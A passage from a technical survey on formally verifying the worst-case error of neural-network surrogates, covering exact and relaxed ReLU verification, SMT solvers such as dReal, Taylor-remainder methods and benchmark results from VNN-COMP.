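y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These conditions force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The network then becomes a set of linear constraints with some binary variables, called a mixed-integer program, and standard solvers can find the exact maximum of its output. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on y and z reduce to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line from before. Linear relaxation is therefore the exact problem without the requirement that every unit be fully on or fully off. Tight values of l and u also help the exact solver, because they can show that a unit is stable and so needs no binary variable.

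Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, postpones the on/off decisions. It is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic, and it extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex first lets the input and output of each ReLU vary separately, then repairs the pairs that violate the ReLU function. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the same pair repeatedly needs repair.

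To check whether g can reach 0.6, Reluplex might first try x = 0.6 with the second unit's output at 0. The unit's input is then 0.1, so its output should also be 0.1. Correcting the output lowers g to 0.5. Raising x to 0.7 brings g back to 0.6, but the unit's input is now 0.2, which doesn't match its output of 0.1. After a few such rounds, the solver splits the problem into two cases. If the unit is on, g = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. If it is off, x is at most 0.5 and so is g. This proves that g never reaches 0.6. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, combines this kind of search with stronger methods for tightening the bounds on each unit.

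The first large test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden units. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

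This progress comes mainly from branch and bound, which combines fast bounds with splitting. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole region and stops if that bound proves the claim. Otherwise, it splits the region and bounds each part separately, repeating this until every part has a proof or one part yields a counterexample. It can split an input's interval in half or split an unstable unit into its on and off cases. For h, one split at x = 0 is enough, because both units are then stable on each side and linear relaxation gives exactly zero.

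In a deep network, a condition such as "this unit is on" cannot usually be written as a smaller input box. β-CROWN instead adds the condition to the bound, multiplied by a number β ≥ 0. If the unit's input z is at least 0 throughout a part of the region, adding βz to an upper bound keeps it valid there, and the verifier adjusts β together with the slopes α to make the bound as tight as possible. The full verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes thousands of such bounds in parallel on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming.

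*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately simple verifier, SuperSimple, that shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by gradient steps, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once, without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu claims, while α,β-CROWN, which uses splitting, proved all 139.

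The choice of what to split also matters, since a poor choice doubles the number of parts without improving the bounds. Davis et al. (2026) studied lookahead, which tries several candidate splits before committing to one. Adding it to Marabou and α,β-CROWN made both consistently faster.

### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in a given box that violates a given linear condition on its outputs. The problem is in NP because once someone specifies which units are on, what remains is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of three-term clauses.

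One encoding turns each logical variable into an input between 0 and 1 and each clause into a ReLU unit. For example, "A or not B or C" becomes ReLU(b − a − c), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, provided the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. To check that they are, two more units per variable compute ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5), which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all of these quantities zero. The network needs only one hidden layer, with one unit per clause and two per variable.

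So unless P = NP, no complete verifier can be efficient on every network. Although a counterexample is easy to check, a proof that none exists may have to cover exponentially many cases.

But the theorem is about the worst case, and it doesn't imply that trained surrogates are hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them.

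As with the exact Lipschitz constant, the hardness also depends on the number of inputs. A layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, but most of them cannot occur if there are few inputs. If it is the only hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight cut through the domain. A hundred cuts divide a two-dimensional domain into at most 5,051 regions and a four-dimensional one into at most about 4.1 million. The network is linear on each region, so solving one linear program per region would give its exact maximum. Many surrogates have only a few inputs, so their exact problems are much easier than the theorem might suggest, at least while the networks are shallow.

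### Semidefinite relaxations

Splitting makes up for loose bounds with more computation. The alternative is to start from a tighter relaxation. The output y of a ReLU with input z satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0,

and no other value of y does. The first two conditions are linear, but the third contains products. A semidefinite relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities and collects these variables in a matrix. True products would give a matrix of rank one. The relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, a condition that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

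The standard version of this relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.5 on h, which is no better than linear relaxation. To see why, let p = ReLU(x) and r = p − x for the first unit, and q = ReLU(−x) and s = q + x for the second. All four quantities are non-negative, pr = 0, qs = 0, and h = r − q. One of the relaxation's optimal solutions assigns −0.5 to the product rs, although neither r nor s can be negative.

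The doubly non-negative relaxation rules this out by requiring that every product of two non-negative quantities also be non-negative. This is enough to solve the example. Since p − r and s − q are both equal to x, a few lines of algebra give

(r − q)² = −(pq + rs).

The left side is at least zero and the right side is at most zero, so r = q and h is exactly zero, with no splitting needed.

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) places this relaxation between the standard one and an exact formulation published in 2022. The exact version requires the matrix to equal BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. It has no relaxation gap, but testing whether a given matrix has this form is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries, which is easy to check.

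Large networks are difficult because the matrix has a row for every unit. The number of variables grows with the square of the network's size, and the time for each step of a standard solver grows with the cube. In a test on networks with k inputs and k hidden layers of k units each, the standard solver ran out of memory at k = 11. Zhang and colleagues instead write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of units.

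But the new problem can have several local optima, and only the global one is guaranteed to give a sound bound. If the solver is minimizing the output and stops at a local minimum above the global one, the lower bound it reports may be false. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a certificate of global optimality. The usual certificate is unavailable because the extra sign conditions allow infinitely many candidates, so the method searches for the candidate matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is largest. If that eigenvalue is not negative, the solution is globally optimal.

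On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden units, the method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the standard semidefinite bounds were often loose. Across all the networks tested, including wider and deeper versions, the relaxation was exact in all but two cases. The two-column solver found its global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape.

These networks are small enough that mixed-integer programming already gives the exact answer, and their weights were random rather than trained. The certificate search is still a semidefinite problem as large as the original, so the sound version of the method doesn't yet scale. The method shows that tight bounds are possible without splitting, but verifying surrogates of practical size still depends on linear relaxation and branch and bound.

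### How large a network can current verifiers handle?

VNN-COMP gives the best public evidence. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%). Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second.

The table lists results for α,β-CROWN on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

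| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier must decide | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | whether a safety certificate for a controller holds in every state | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | whether collision advice meets set rules | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | whether a controller stays within a margin of a linear model | 60 of 60 |
| NN4Sys | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | mainly whether prediction errors stay within limits | 194 of 194 |
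| ML4ACOPF | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | whether predicted power-grid settings violate limits too much | 68 of 69 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | whether small pixel changes alter an image's class | 18 of 18 |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | the same, for small vision transformers | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 network is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but the verifier settled every VGG16 problem and only 62% of the transformer problems. Transformers multiply computed quantities by each other, and these products are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region. The image benchmarks cover only tiny changes to one image at a time, and some of the VGG16 problems change a single pixel, so most units are stable. Nobody has verified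 a network of that size over its entire input space.

A surrogate's domain is usually the full range of its inputs, so Cersyve, ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN are better comparisons. LinearizeNN is the closest to verifying a surrogate, because its task is to check whether a network and a simpler function differ by more than a stated margin. Nine verifiers solved all 60 of its problems. This suggests that networks with a few inputs and up to a few hundred thousand parameters can be verified if the tolerance is not too tight and the true function is as simple as a linear one. A more complex true function may itself require further splitting.

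Some problems remain hard for every verifier. One new benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, but it deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The best verifier solved 38 of the 60 problems.

A high score does not always mean a better method. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the overall winner. A reported proof counts unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. A bug in ACT could therefore have gone unnoticed.

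The year before, a verifier called NNV had reported 190 proofs on a set of 200 image problems. When the organisers allowed for rounding by also accepting counterexamples that missed the required threshold by no more than 10⁻⁶, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong.

### Are there networks that are easy to bound?

Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different interval bounds. On [0, 1], the network g from the start of this section equals

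0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x).

Here x appears only once. Its unit's output lies in [0, 0.5], so interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 0.5] instead of [−0.5, 1].

Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded domain. Baader and colleagues proved that, for any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose lower and upper interval bounds on every box in the domain are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box. If the box is a single point, this is the ordinary universal approximation theorem.

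The proof cuts f horizontally into thin slices and builds a separate network for each slice. Each network adds up bumps, one for each of many boxes on a fine grid, then clips the sum at 1. Because of the clipping, interval arithmetic can't overestimate a slice by more than the slice's height. Only four slices can contribute to the error, two near the minimum of f on the box and two near its maximum. The other slices are clearly full or clearly empty, and their interval bounds are exact.

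*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. The loose bounds of interval arithmetic thus come from a network's weights, and any continuous function can be approximated by a network that avoids them.

However, the construction is far too large to use. A grid with ten cells per axis in four dimensions contains more than nine million boxes, and every slice may need bumps for many of them. Wang and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient construction exists. Suppose a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to find its range to within δ. This is trivial if δ is above 1/2, because we can always answer 0.5, but if δ is below 1/2 it is harder than any NP-complete problem, unless coNP is contained in NP. A fast way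 to convert any network into one with tight interval bounds would solve this task, since one pass of interval arithmetic through the converted network would give the range. The same argument applies to linear relaxation and every other fast bounding method.

One can include the interval bounds in the training loss, so that training favours weights with tight bounds, but this lowers accuracy. Baader and colleagues reported that the best such network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, classified 49% of test images correctly, and that for 32% there was a proof that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel could alter the classification. Ordinary networks exceeded 95% accuracy. By 2026, a network in the VNN-COMP benchmark had reached 57% accuracy, with proofs for 35% of the images.

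## How is the error bounded when the true function has a formula?

When the true function has a formula, a program can reason about f over a whole box at once, just as the methods of the previous section do for the network. The query is whether the domain X contains an input x with

|f(x) − N(x)| > ε.

An input x where the error exceeds ε would disprove the claimed bound, so a sound method that shows there is no such x proves that the worst-case error is at most ε.

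An SMT solver can accept this query without simplifying its nonlinear terms. A faster alternative is to replace f on each small box with a linear function plus a bounded remainder, so that an ordinary network verifier can solve the resulting problem.

### Why f and N need to be bounded together

Bounding f and N separately and then subtracting can give a loose error bound, because this method doesn't use the fact that both functions receive the same x. In the running example, x² and N(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) both range over [0, 1] on the domain [0, 1], so subtraction proves only that the error is at most 1, while the true worst-case error is 1/16. Interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−1, 1] for the same reason.

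Splitting the domain tightens the separate bounds only slowly. On the box [0.75, 0.75 + w], the maximum of N is 0.625 + 1.5w and the minimum of x² is 0.5625, so the separate bounds allow an error of 0.0625 + 1.5w. Meeting the tolerance of 0.07 requires w = 0.005, or 200 boxes of equal width. A method that tracks how both functions depend on x needs only two, as an example below shows. With four inputs and the same number of boxes per axis, the counts would be 1.6 billion and 16. Better training doesn't solve the problem, because even for a perfect surrogate the separate bounds allow an error as large as the range of f on the box.

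The same problem arises when a network controls a physical system, because the network's output affects the system's next state, which is the network's next input. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) encloses the equations of motion between flat surfaces and passes them to a bound-propagation method together with the network. The bounds then track how the quantities depend on each other from one time step to the next. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier verifiers.

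### What an SMT solver can decide

If f is a polynomial, an exact algorithm can answer the query, although it can be extremely slow. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the query splits into finitely many systems of polynomial inequalities, and an algorithm can decide whether each system has a solution.

Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so a formula with sine can express that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether that is true for every polynomial. Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti note in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) that the problem is undecidable even for formulas with a single variable. With the exponential function instead of sine, the problem has been proved decidable only under the assumption that Schanuel's conjecture,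 an open problem in number theory, is true.

The encoding above needs an unbounded range for x, but a surrogate's domain is bounded. On a bounded domain, exact equality is still difficult to decide. A program can compute a sine or an exponential to any number of digits, but it may be unable to determine whether two quantities are equal even if they agree to a thousand digits. This problem would arise when checking whether the error exceeds ε if the worst-case error is exactly ε.

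Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoided this difficulty by allowing a small numerical slack δ > 0. In their version of the problem, the solver may give one of two answers:

- "unsat", which means that the original query has no solution;
- "δ-sat", which means that the query has a solution after every condition in it has been loosened by δ.

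For a surrogate, the loosened query is whether some x has an error above ε − δ. An "unsat" answer still proves the bound ε, but "δ-sat" shows only that some error exceeds ε − δ. In the running example with δ = 0.001, the solver must return "δ-sat" for any ε below 0.0625 and "unsat" for any ε of 0.0635 or more. In between, both answers are correct and the solver may return either.

Gao and colleagues proved that this weaker problem is decidable on bounded domains for a wide range of functions. Their proof is similar to the earlier covering argument with Lipschitz constants, but the limit on how fast the functions can change now comes from the formula. To decide whether an expression can be zero, one picks a grid so fine that the expression changes by less than δ/4 between any input and a nearby grid point, and computes its value at every grid point to within δ/8. If some computed value has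 absolute value below δ/2, the answer is "δ-sat". Otherwise, the true absolute value is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and more than δ/8 everywhere else, so the expression is never zero and the answer is "unsat".

Bounding the error has been shown to be NP-complete for formulas built from polynomials, exponentials and sines, like the exact verification of ReLU networks. If the formula contains solutions of differential equations, the problem can be harder, sometimes PSPACE-complete.

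A grid would be far too slow in practice. dReal, an SMT solver released in 2013, instead uses a branch-and-prune algorithm, which discards parts of a box that cannot contain a solution and splits the box when it can discard no more. In the left half of the running example, with ε = 0.07, a counterexample in [0, 0.5] needs 0.5x − x² > 0.07. Since x² is at least 0, x must be above 0.14. That puts x² above 0.0196, so x must be above 0.179. Repeating this step raises the lower limit past 0.5 after fourteen rounds, which proves that the box contains no counterexample.

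With ε = 1/16, the same steps push the lower limit towards 0.25 but never past it, because the error at 0.25 is exactly 1/16. The algorithm ends with a tiny box around 0.25 that it can neither discard nor confirm, and returns "δ-sat".

A "δ-sat" answer does not mean that a formula probably has a solution. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues ran dReal on 2,512 test formulas with δ = 0.001, and it returned "δ-sat" for 558 of them. Their own solver proved that 226 of these have no solution. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁹ made little difference to dReal's results. These were general test problems rather than surrogates. For a surrogate, one can easily check the answer by evaluating f and N at the point that the solver returns.

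### Training on the counterexamples

A counterexample also shows where the network needs more training. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, used this in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Sample points from the domain and train the network to minimise its squared error on them.
2. Give dReal the query for the tolerance ε.
3. If dReal answers "unsat", stop, because the bound holds.
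4. Otherwise, add the counterexample and some new points near it to the training data, and train again.

If the user has no tolerance in mind, the loop sets ε somewhat above the largest error on the training points, which makes the proof more likely to succeed.

Suppose the two-unit network has been trained on the points 0, 0.5 and 1, where it is exact, and ε is 0.05. dReal could return x = 0.25, where the error is 1/16. If retraining on the four points changes only the constant added to the output, the best least-squares fit lowers that constant by 1/64. The error N(x) − x² then ranges from −1/64 to 3/64. The worst-case error is about 0.047, which is below ε, so the next check succeeds.

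With ε = 0.03, the loop would never end if retraining could change only this constant. Even the best constant leaves a worst-case error of 1/32, or about 0.031, so every retrained network would have a counterexample. The user would have to let training change the other weights too, or accept a larger tolerance. The final bound is sound however many rounds the loop takes, because it depends only on the last "unsat" result.

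Abate and colleagues wanted networks with few linear pieces, which they could pass to existing tools for checking the safety of piecewise linear systems. Their networks had between 10 and 28 hidden units and approximated systems with up to three variables. Building the surrogate and checking the system's safety together took between 19 and 308 seconds. Certification took most of the loop's time. They named the safety-checking tool and the computation SMT solving requires as the two main obstacles to larger networks and more variables.

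### Replacing the formula with a line and a remainder

Mathiesen and colleagues removed the nonlinear solver. On a box with centre c, they replace f with its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function that has the same value and the same slopes as f at c. They then compute two numbers, R_min and R_max, that enclose the remainder, which is the difference between f and this linear function:

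f(c) + ∇f(c)·(x − c) + R_min ≤ f(x) ≤ f(c) + ∇f(c)·(x − c) + R_max for every x in the box.

For a function of one input, Taylor's theorem bounds the remainder of the linear approximation at the center of the box by M·r²/2, where r is half the width of the box and M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on it. The function's formula makes it possible to bound the second derivative over the whole box.

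Knowing the sign of the curvature gives tighter bounds on the remainder. A convex function such as x² never goes below its tangent, so R_min is 0 and R_max is the function minus the tangent at one of the two ends of the box. For a concave function such as √x, R_max is 0 and R_min is that difference at one of the ends. For a composition such as exp(x²), the method first encloses the inner function, then encloses the outer function over the resulting range. It multiplies the inner remainder by the outer function's slope at the centre and adds the outer function's remainder.

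What is left of the query is two inequalities for each output of the network:

f(c) + ∇f(c)·(x − c) + R_max − N(x) ≥ ε,

N(x) − f(c) − ∇f(c)·(x − c) − R_min ≥ ε.

If no x in the box satisfies either inequality, the error on the box is below ε. Within a box, f(c), ∇f(c), R_min and R_max are fixed numbers, so the network's ReLUs are the only nonlinear parts of the inequalities. Mathiesen and colleagues pass the inequalities to Marabou, which can solve such problems exactly.

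The method splits a box without calling Marabou if R_max − R_min is larger than ε, because the linear function is then too crude. It also splits a box if Marabou finds a solution x where the true error is at most ε, which means the remainder caused a false alarm.

Marabou treats the network exactly, so only the remainder makes the bound loose, and the remainder goes to zero as the boxes shrink. If f is smooth and rounding errors are ignored, the method therefore eventually certifies any tolerance above the worst-case error and finds a counterexample for any tolerance below it. It can run forever only if the tolerance exactly equals the worst-case error, which is the same case that dReal needs its slack to handle.

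### The example in three boxes

For f(x) = x² and ε = 0.07, the method starts with the whole domain [0, 1]. The tangent at the centre is x − 0.25, and the remainder, (x − 0.5)², lies between 0 and 0.25. This range is wider than 0.07, so the method splits the domain in half.

On [0, 0.5], the tangent at 0.25 is 0.5x − 0.0625 and the remainder (x − 0.25)² lies between 0 and 0.0625. This gives

0.5x − 0.0625 ≤ x² ≤ 0.5x.

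The network is N(x) = 0.5x on this box. The upper line minus N is 0 and N minus the lower line is 0.0625 throughout the box. Neither difference reaches 0.07, so Marabou finds no solution and the box passes.

On [0.5, 1], the tangent at 0.75 gives

1.5x − 0.5625 ≤ x² ≤ 1.5x − 0.5,

and N(x) = 1.5x − 0.5. The gaps are again 0 and 0.0625, so this box passes too. The certified bound from the two boxes is exactly 1/16, the true worst-case error. Without the convexity rule, the remainder could be anywhere from −0.0625 to 0.0625 and the bound would be twice as large.

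The centres of the two boxes in this example happen to be the points where the error is largest, and each tangent is exact at the centre of its box. If the method had started with four equal boxes, the tangent on [0, 0.25] would be 0.25x − 0.015625, taken at x = 0.125. N minus this line reaches 0.078 at x = 0.25, so Marabou could return that point even though the true error there is only 0.0625. All four boxes would cause such a false alarm and need one more split, so the method would check twelve boxes instead of three. Smaller boxes therefore don't always give a tighter bound immediately, although they do eventually.

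### Splitting only where the function curves

With several inputs, the method halves a box along one axis. To select the axis, it moves a small distance from the centre along each one in turn and measures how far the linear function is from f. It then halves the box along the axis with the largest difference.

This rule is a heuristic. For f(x, y) = xy, the remainder is not zero, but moving along one axis at a time shows no difference because the product is linear in each input separately. A poor choice of axis takes more time but can't produce a false bound.

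The method also treats each output separately, which can save a great deal of work. The jet-engine benchmark has two inputs and two outputs:

f₁(x, y) = −y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.1,

f₂(x, y) = 3x − y.

The second output is linear, so its remainder is zero and a single box is enough. The first output curves only in the direction of x, so the method never has to split y. If all outputs had to share the same boxes, the second would be split everywhere the first is.

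Box sizes also adapt to the curvature along an axis. The water-tank benchmark uses f(x) = 1.5 − √x on [0.1, 10]. The second derivative of √x is a thousand times as large at 0.1 as at 10. Since the remainder grows with the square of a box's width, boxes near 0.1 must be about 32 times narrower than those near 10. An even grid would have to use the narrow width everywhere.

### The benchmarks

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with dReal on the systems from *Neural Abstractions* and several others. The larger networks each had three hidden layers of 64 units and about 8,600 weights and biases. The times in the table for these networks come from an earlier version of the paper.

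| System | Inputs | ε | First-order models | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 3.1 s | 459 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.165 | 4.8 s | 235 s |
| Non-Lipschitz field 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 9.5 s | over 1 hour |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.04 | 14 s | over 1 hour |
| Non-Lipschitz field 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 40 s | over 1 hour |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 47 s | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 134 s | over 1 hour |
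| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 160 s | over 1 hour |
| Sine 2D | 2 | 0.02 | 193 s | over 1 hour |

The method certified the whole domain for every system, while dReal reached the one-hour limit on seven of the nine. The latest version of the paper reports faster times, with 0.56 seconds for the water tank (about 820 times faster than dReal) and about 95 seconds for the slowest system. It also adds a spacecraft with seven inputs, whose network also passed.

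dReal is competitive on small networks. On six networks with 10 to 28 hidden units, it never took more than 40 seconds, and it was faster than the first-order method on three of them. Mathiesen and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of translating each problem for Marabou.

The difference in running time appears as the networks grow. When the water tank network went from 12 hidden units to 192 and the tolerance tightened from 0.097 to 0.007, dReal's time rose from 0.017 seconds to 459, a factor of 27,000, while the first-order method's time tripled. This is probably because dReal relies on interval arithmetic, whose bounds get looser with every layer, so it has to split the domain into ever smaller boxes. Marabou was built for ReLU networks and doesn't have this problem.

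Systems with more inputs do not always take longer. The slowest system in the table has only two inputs, and each of its outputs is the sine of a single input. It is probably slow because the tolerance is 0.02 on a domain more than six units wide. The seven-input spacecraft is easier than its number of inputs suggests, because two of its five outputs are linear and one input (the angle around the Earth) appears in none of the formulas.

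A system in which every output curves in every direction would be much harder. The remainder shrinks with the square of a box's width, so reducing it to a quarter takes twice as many boxes along each axis. With d inputs, the total number of boxes grows by a factor of 2^d, which is 16 for d = 4 and 128 for d = 7. Mathiesen and colleagues identify this exponential growth as the main remaining limitation.

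This is the same growth as in the earlier calculation with samples and second derivatives. However, that calculation required the error to have no kinks between samples, which ruled out most ReLU networks. Here only f needs a second derivative, because Marabou handles the network's kinks exactly. Each box also requires a call to a verifier rather than a run of a slow simulator.

### Leaving room for the proof

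The remainder can be no larger than the gap between the network's true error and the tolerance. A smaller worst-case error widens this gap, so the proof can use larger boxes. Alternatively, the user can set a tighter tolerance for the same amount of computation.

For this reason, Mathiesen and colleagues train with a loss that contains the largest error as well as the average:

average error over the batch + 0.001 × largest error in the batch.

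Each batch consists of 4,096 new random points from the domain.

The two terms can favour different networks. Suppose training can change only the constant added to the output of the two-unit network. Minimising the average size of the error lowers the output by 3/64 and leaves a worst-case error of 3/64, whereas minimising the largest error lowers the output by 2/64 and leaves a worst-case error of 2/64.

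The second term has a weight of 0.001, so it would barely change the constant in this example. It matters more for narrow spikes. If a spike covers a fraction p of the domain, reducing its height by 1 lowers the average by about p and the second term by up to 0.001. The second term can therefore have the larger effect when a spike covers less than a thousandth of the domain.

But the term can act only on spikes that the batch samples. A spike that covers a millionth of the domain would appear in about one batch in 250. Bemporad's controller test, described earlier, also suggests that the loss alone has limited value, since nearly all the improvement came from searching for bad inputs and adding them to the data. Counterexamples from a verifier can be added in the same way, as in the loop of Abate and colleagues.

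### Compressing a large network

In the compression test mentioned at the start, the true function was itself a network. Mathiesen and colleagues first trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units (4.2 million parameters) to predict the Lorenz system, a set of three equations known for its chaotic behaviour. They then trained a network with five layers of 128 units (about 67,000 parameters) to imitate the large one.

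A ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks, so Taylor's theorem doesn't apply. CROWN supplies the linear functions instead, one above the large network and one below it on each box. The rest of the method stays the same.

With a tolerance of 0.6, the verifier ran for 89 hours on a desktop processor and processed 3.5 million boxes. The domain is 60 units wide in each direction, so the tolerance is 1% of its width.

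The number of boxes gives a rough estimate of how much longer the verification would take with another input. Each split replaces one box with two, so about half of the 3.5 million boxes were not split further. If these were shared equally among the three outputs and spread evenly over the three inputs, each input's range would be divided into about 84 intervals. A fourth input that needed the same resolution would multiply the time by 84, from 89 hours to about ten months. The real boxes are not evenly spread, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

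A network with millions of parameters can be the true function in such a proof, but the proof is demanding even with three inputs and a modest tolerance. The certificate bounds only the distance between the two networks. Bounding the small network's distance from the Lorenz system would require adding the large network's worst-case error, which needs a separate proof.

### Verifying f and N as one expression

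Newer verifiers can accept the true function's formula directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how α,β-CROWN proves that F(x) > 0 on a box, where F may combine networks with other nonlinear functions that the tool supports. The claim about a surrogate's error fits this form, with one proof for

F(x) = ε − f(x) + N(x)

and another for

F(x) = ε + f(x) − N(x).

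The verifier uses branch and bound, as it does for a network alone. Because f and N are parts of the same expression, both remain functions of the same x.

The main difference from the method of Mathiesen and colleagues is how much work goes into each box. Marabou solves the network exactly, which is slow but avoids unnecessary splits. α,β-CROWN computes looser bounds faster and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. One could also keep the Taylor expansion and replace only Marabou, because the check on each box is then whether the network stays within a margin of a linear function, as in the LinearizeNN benchmark described earlier.

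dReal remains in use alongside these tools. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses both dReal and α,β-CROWN to verify networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system is stable because their value falls along every trajectory. At the resting point itself the value stops falling, so the inequality to prove becomes an equality there, and the margin around it shrinks to nothing. Neither a small slack nor smaller boxes can fully deal with such a tie. The paper therefore proves the inequality near the resting point with a separate mathematical argument and leaves only the rest of the region to the solvers. A surrogate's user would face the same problem with a tolerance that shrinks to zero at some input, such as one set as a percentage of f(x) where f(x) can be zero.

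## What if the true function is the answer to an optimisation problem?

Many surrogates replace a solver, so f(x) is the answer the solver finds for the input x. That answer usually has no formula, but it must meet exact conditions to be correct. It must either satisfy certain equations or have an objective value no higher than that of any alternative that meets the constraints.

A proof can use these conditions in place of a formula for the true function. The true answer becomes an unknown y, and the verifier maximises |y − N(x)| over every x in the domain and every y that meets the conditions for that x. If only the correct answer meets them, the maximum is the worst-case error. If some wrong answers also meet them, the maximum may be larger than the worst-case error, but it is still a certified bound.

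### Optimality conditions as constraints

Suppose a controller receives an input x between 0 and 1 and should choose the action u closest to 2x, but u may not exceed 1. It therefore minimises (u − 2x)² subject to u ≤ 1. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe the optimum with the help of an extra number μ, the multiplier of the limit:

2(u − 2x) + μ = 0, u ≤ 1, μ ≥ 0, μ(1 − u) = 0.

The last condition means that μ = 0 or u = 1. For a convex problem like this one, the KKT conditions hold at the optimum and only there.

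Let the surrogate be N(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.6), which equals 2x up to x = 0.6 and 1.2 after that. If μ = 0, then u = 2x and x is at most 0.5, so the network is exact. If u = 1, then x is at least 0.5 and N(x) is between 1 and 1.2, so the worst-case error is 0.2.

A solver can handle the choice between μ = 0 and u = 1 with a variable r that is 0 or 1, just as it handles a ReLU:

μ ≤ M·r, 1 − u ≤ M(1 − r).

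The constant M must be an upper bound on both μ and 1 − u, and here M = 2 is enough. If M is too small, the program may exclude the true answer and return a false bound. With a suitable M, the network and the optimality conditions form one mixed-integer program.

A user might want a surrogate for an optimisation problem to respect the problem's limits as well as stay close to the optimal answer. The surrogate in the example violates the limit u ≤ 1 by up to 0.2. A network that always outputs 0 would never violate this limit, but its distance from the optimum would reach 1. Bounding the violation is easier than bounding the distance, because it requires the network and the limits but not the true answer.

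A user may also care how far the objective value of the network's answer is above the permitted minimum, but this gap can be misleading if the answer breaks the limits. At x = 1, the surrogate's action of 1.2 breaks the limit and has an objective value of 0.64, which is lower than the best permitted action's value of 1.

### Optimal power flow with linear equations

Optimal power flow is the search for the cheapest workable generator settings. Its "DC" version is a linear approximation that holds every voltage magnitude constant. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, gave the first worst-case guarantees for neural networks that learn the DC version. Their neural networks had three hidden layers of 50 units, and each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

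The table compares the computed worst cases with the largest values in the 100,000 training and test samples. Distance is a percentage of a generator's range, and extra cost is a percentage of the cost at full load. All values are averages over five networks.

| Buses | Largest distance in the data | Worst-case distance | Largest extra cost in the data | Worst-case extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
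| 9 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 6.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 39 | 6.2% | 64.4% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 57 | 0.5% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 118 | 35.0% | 265.7% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

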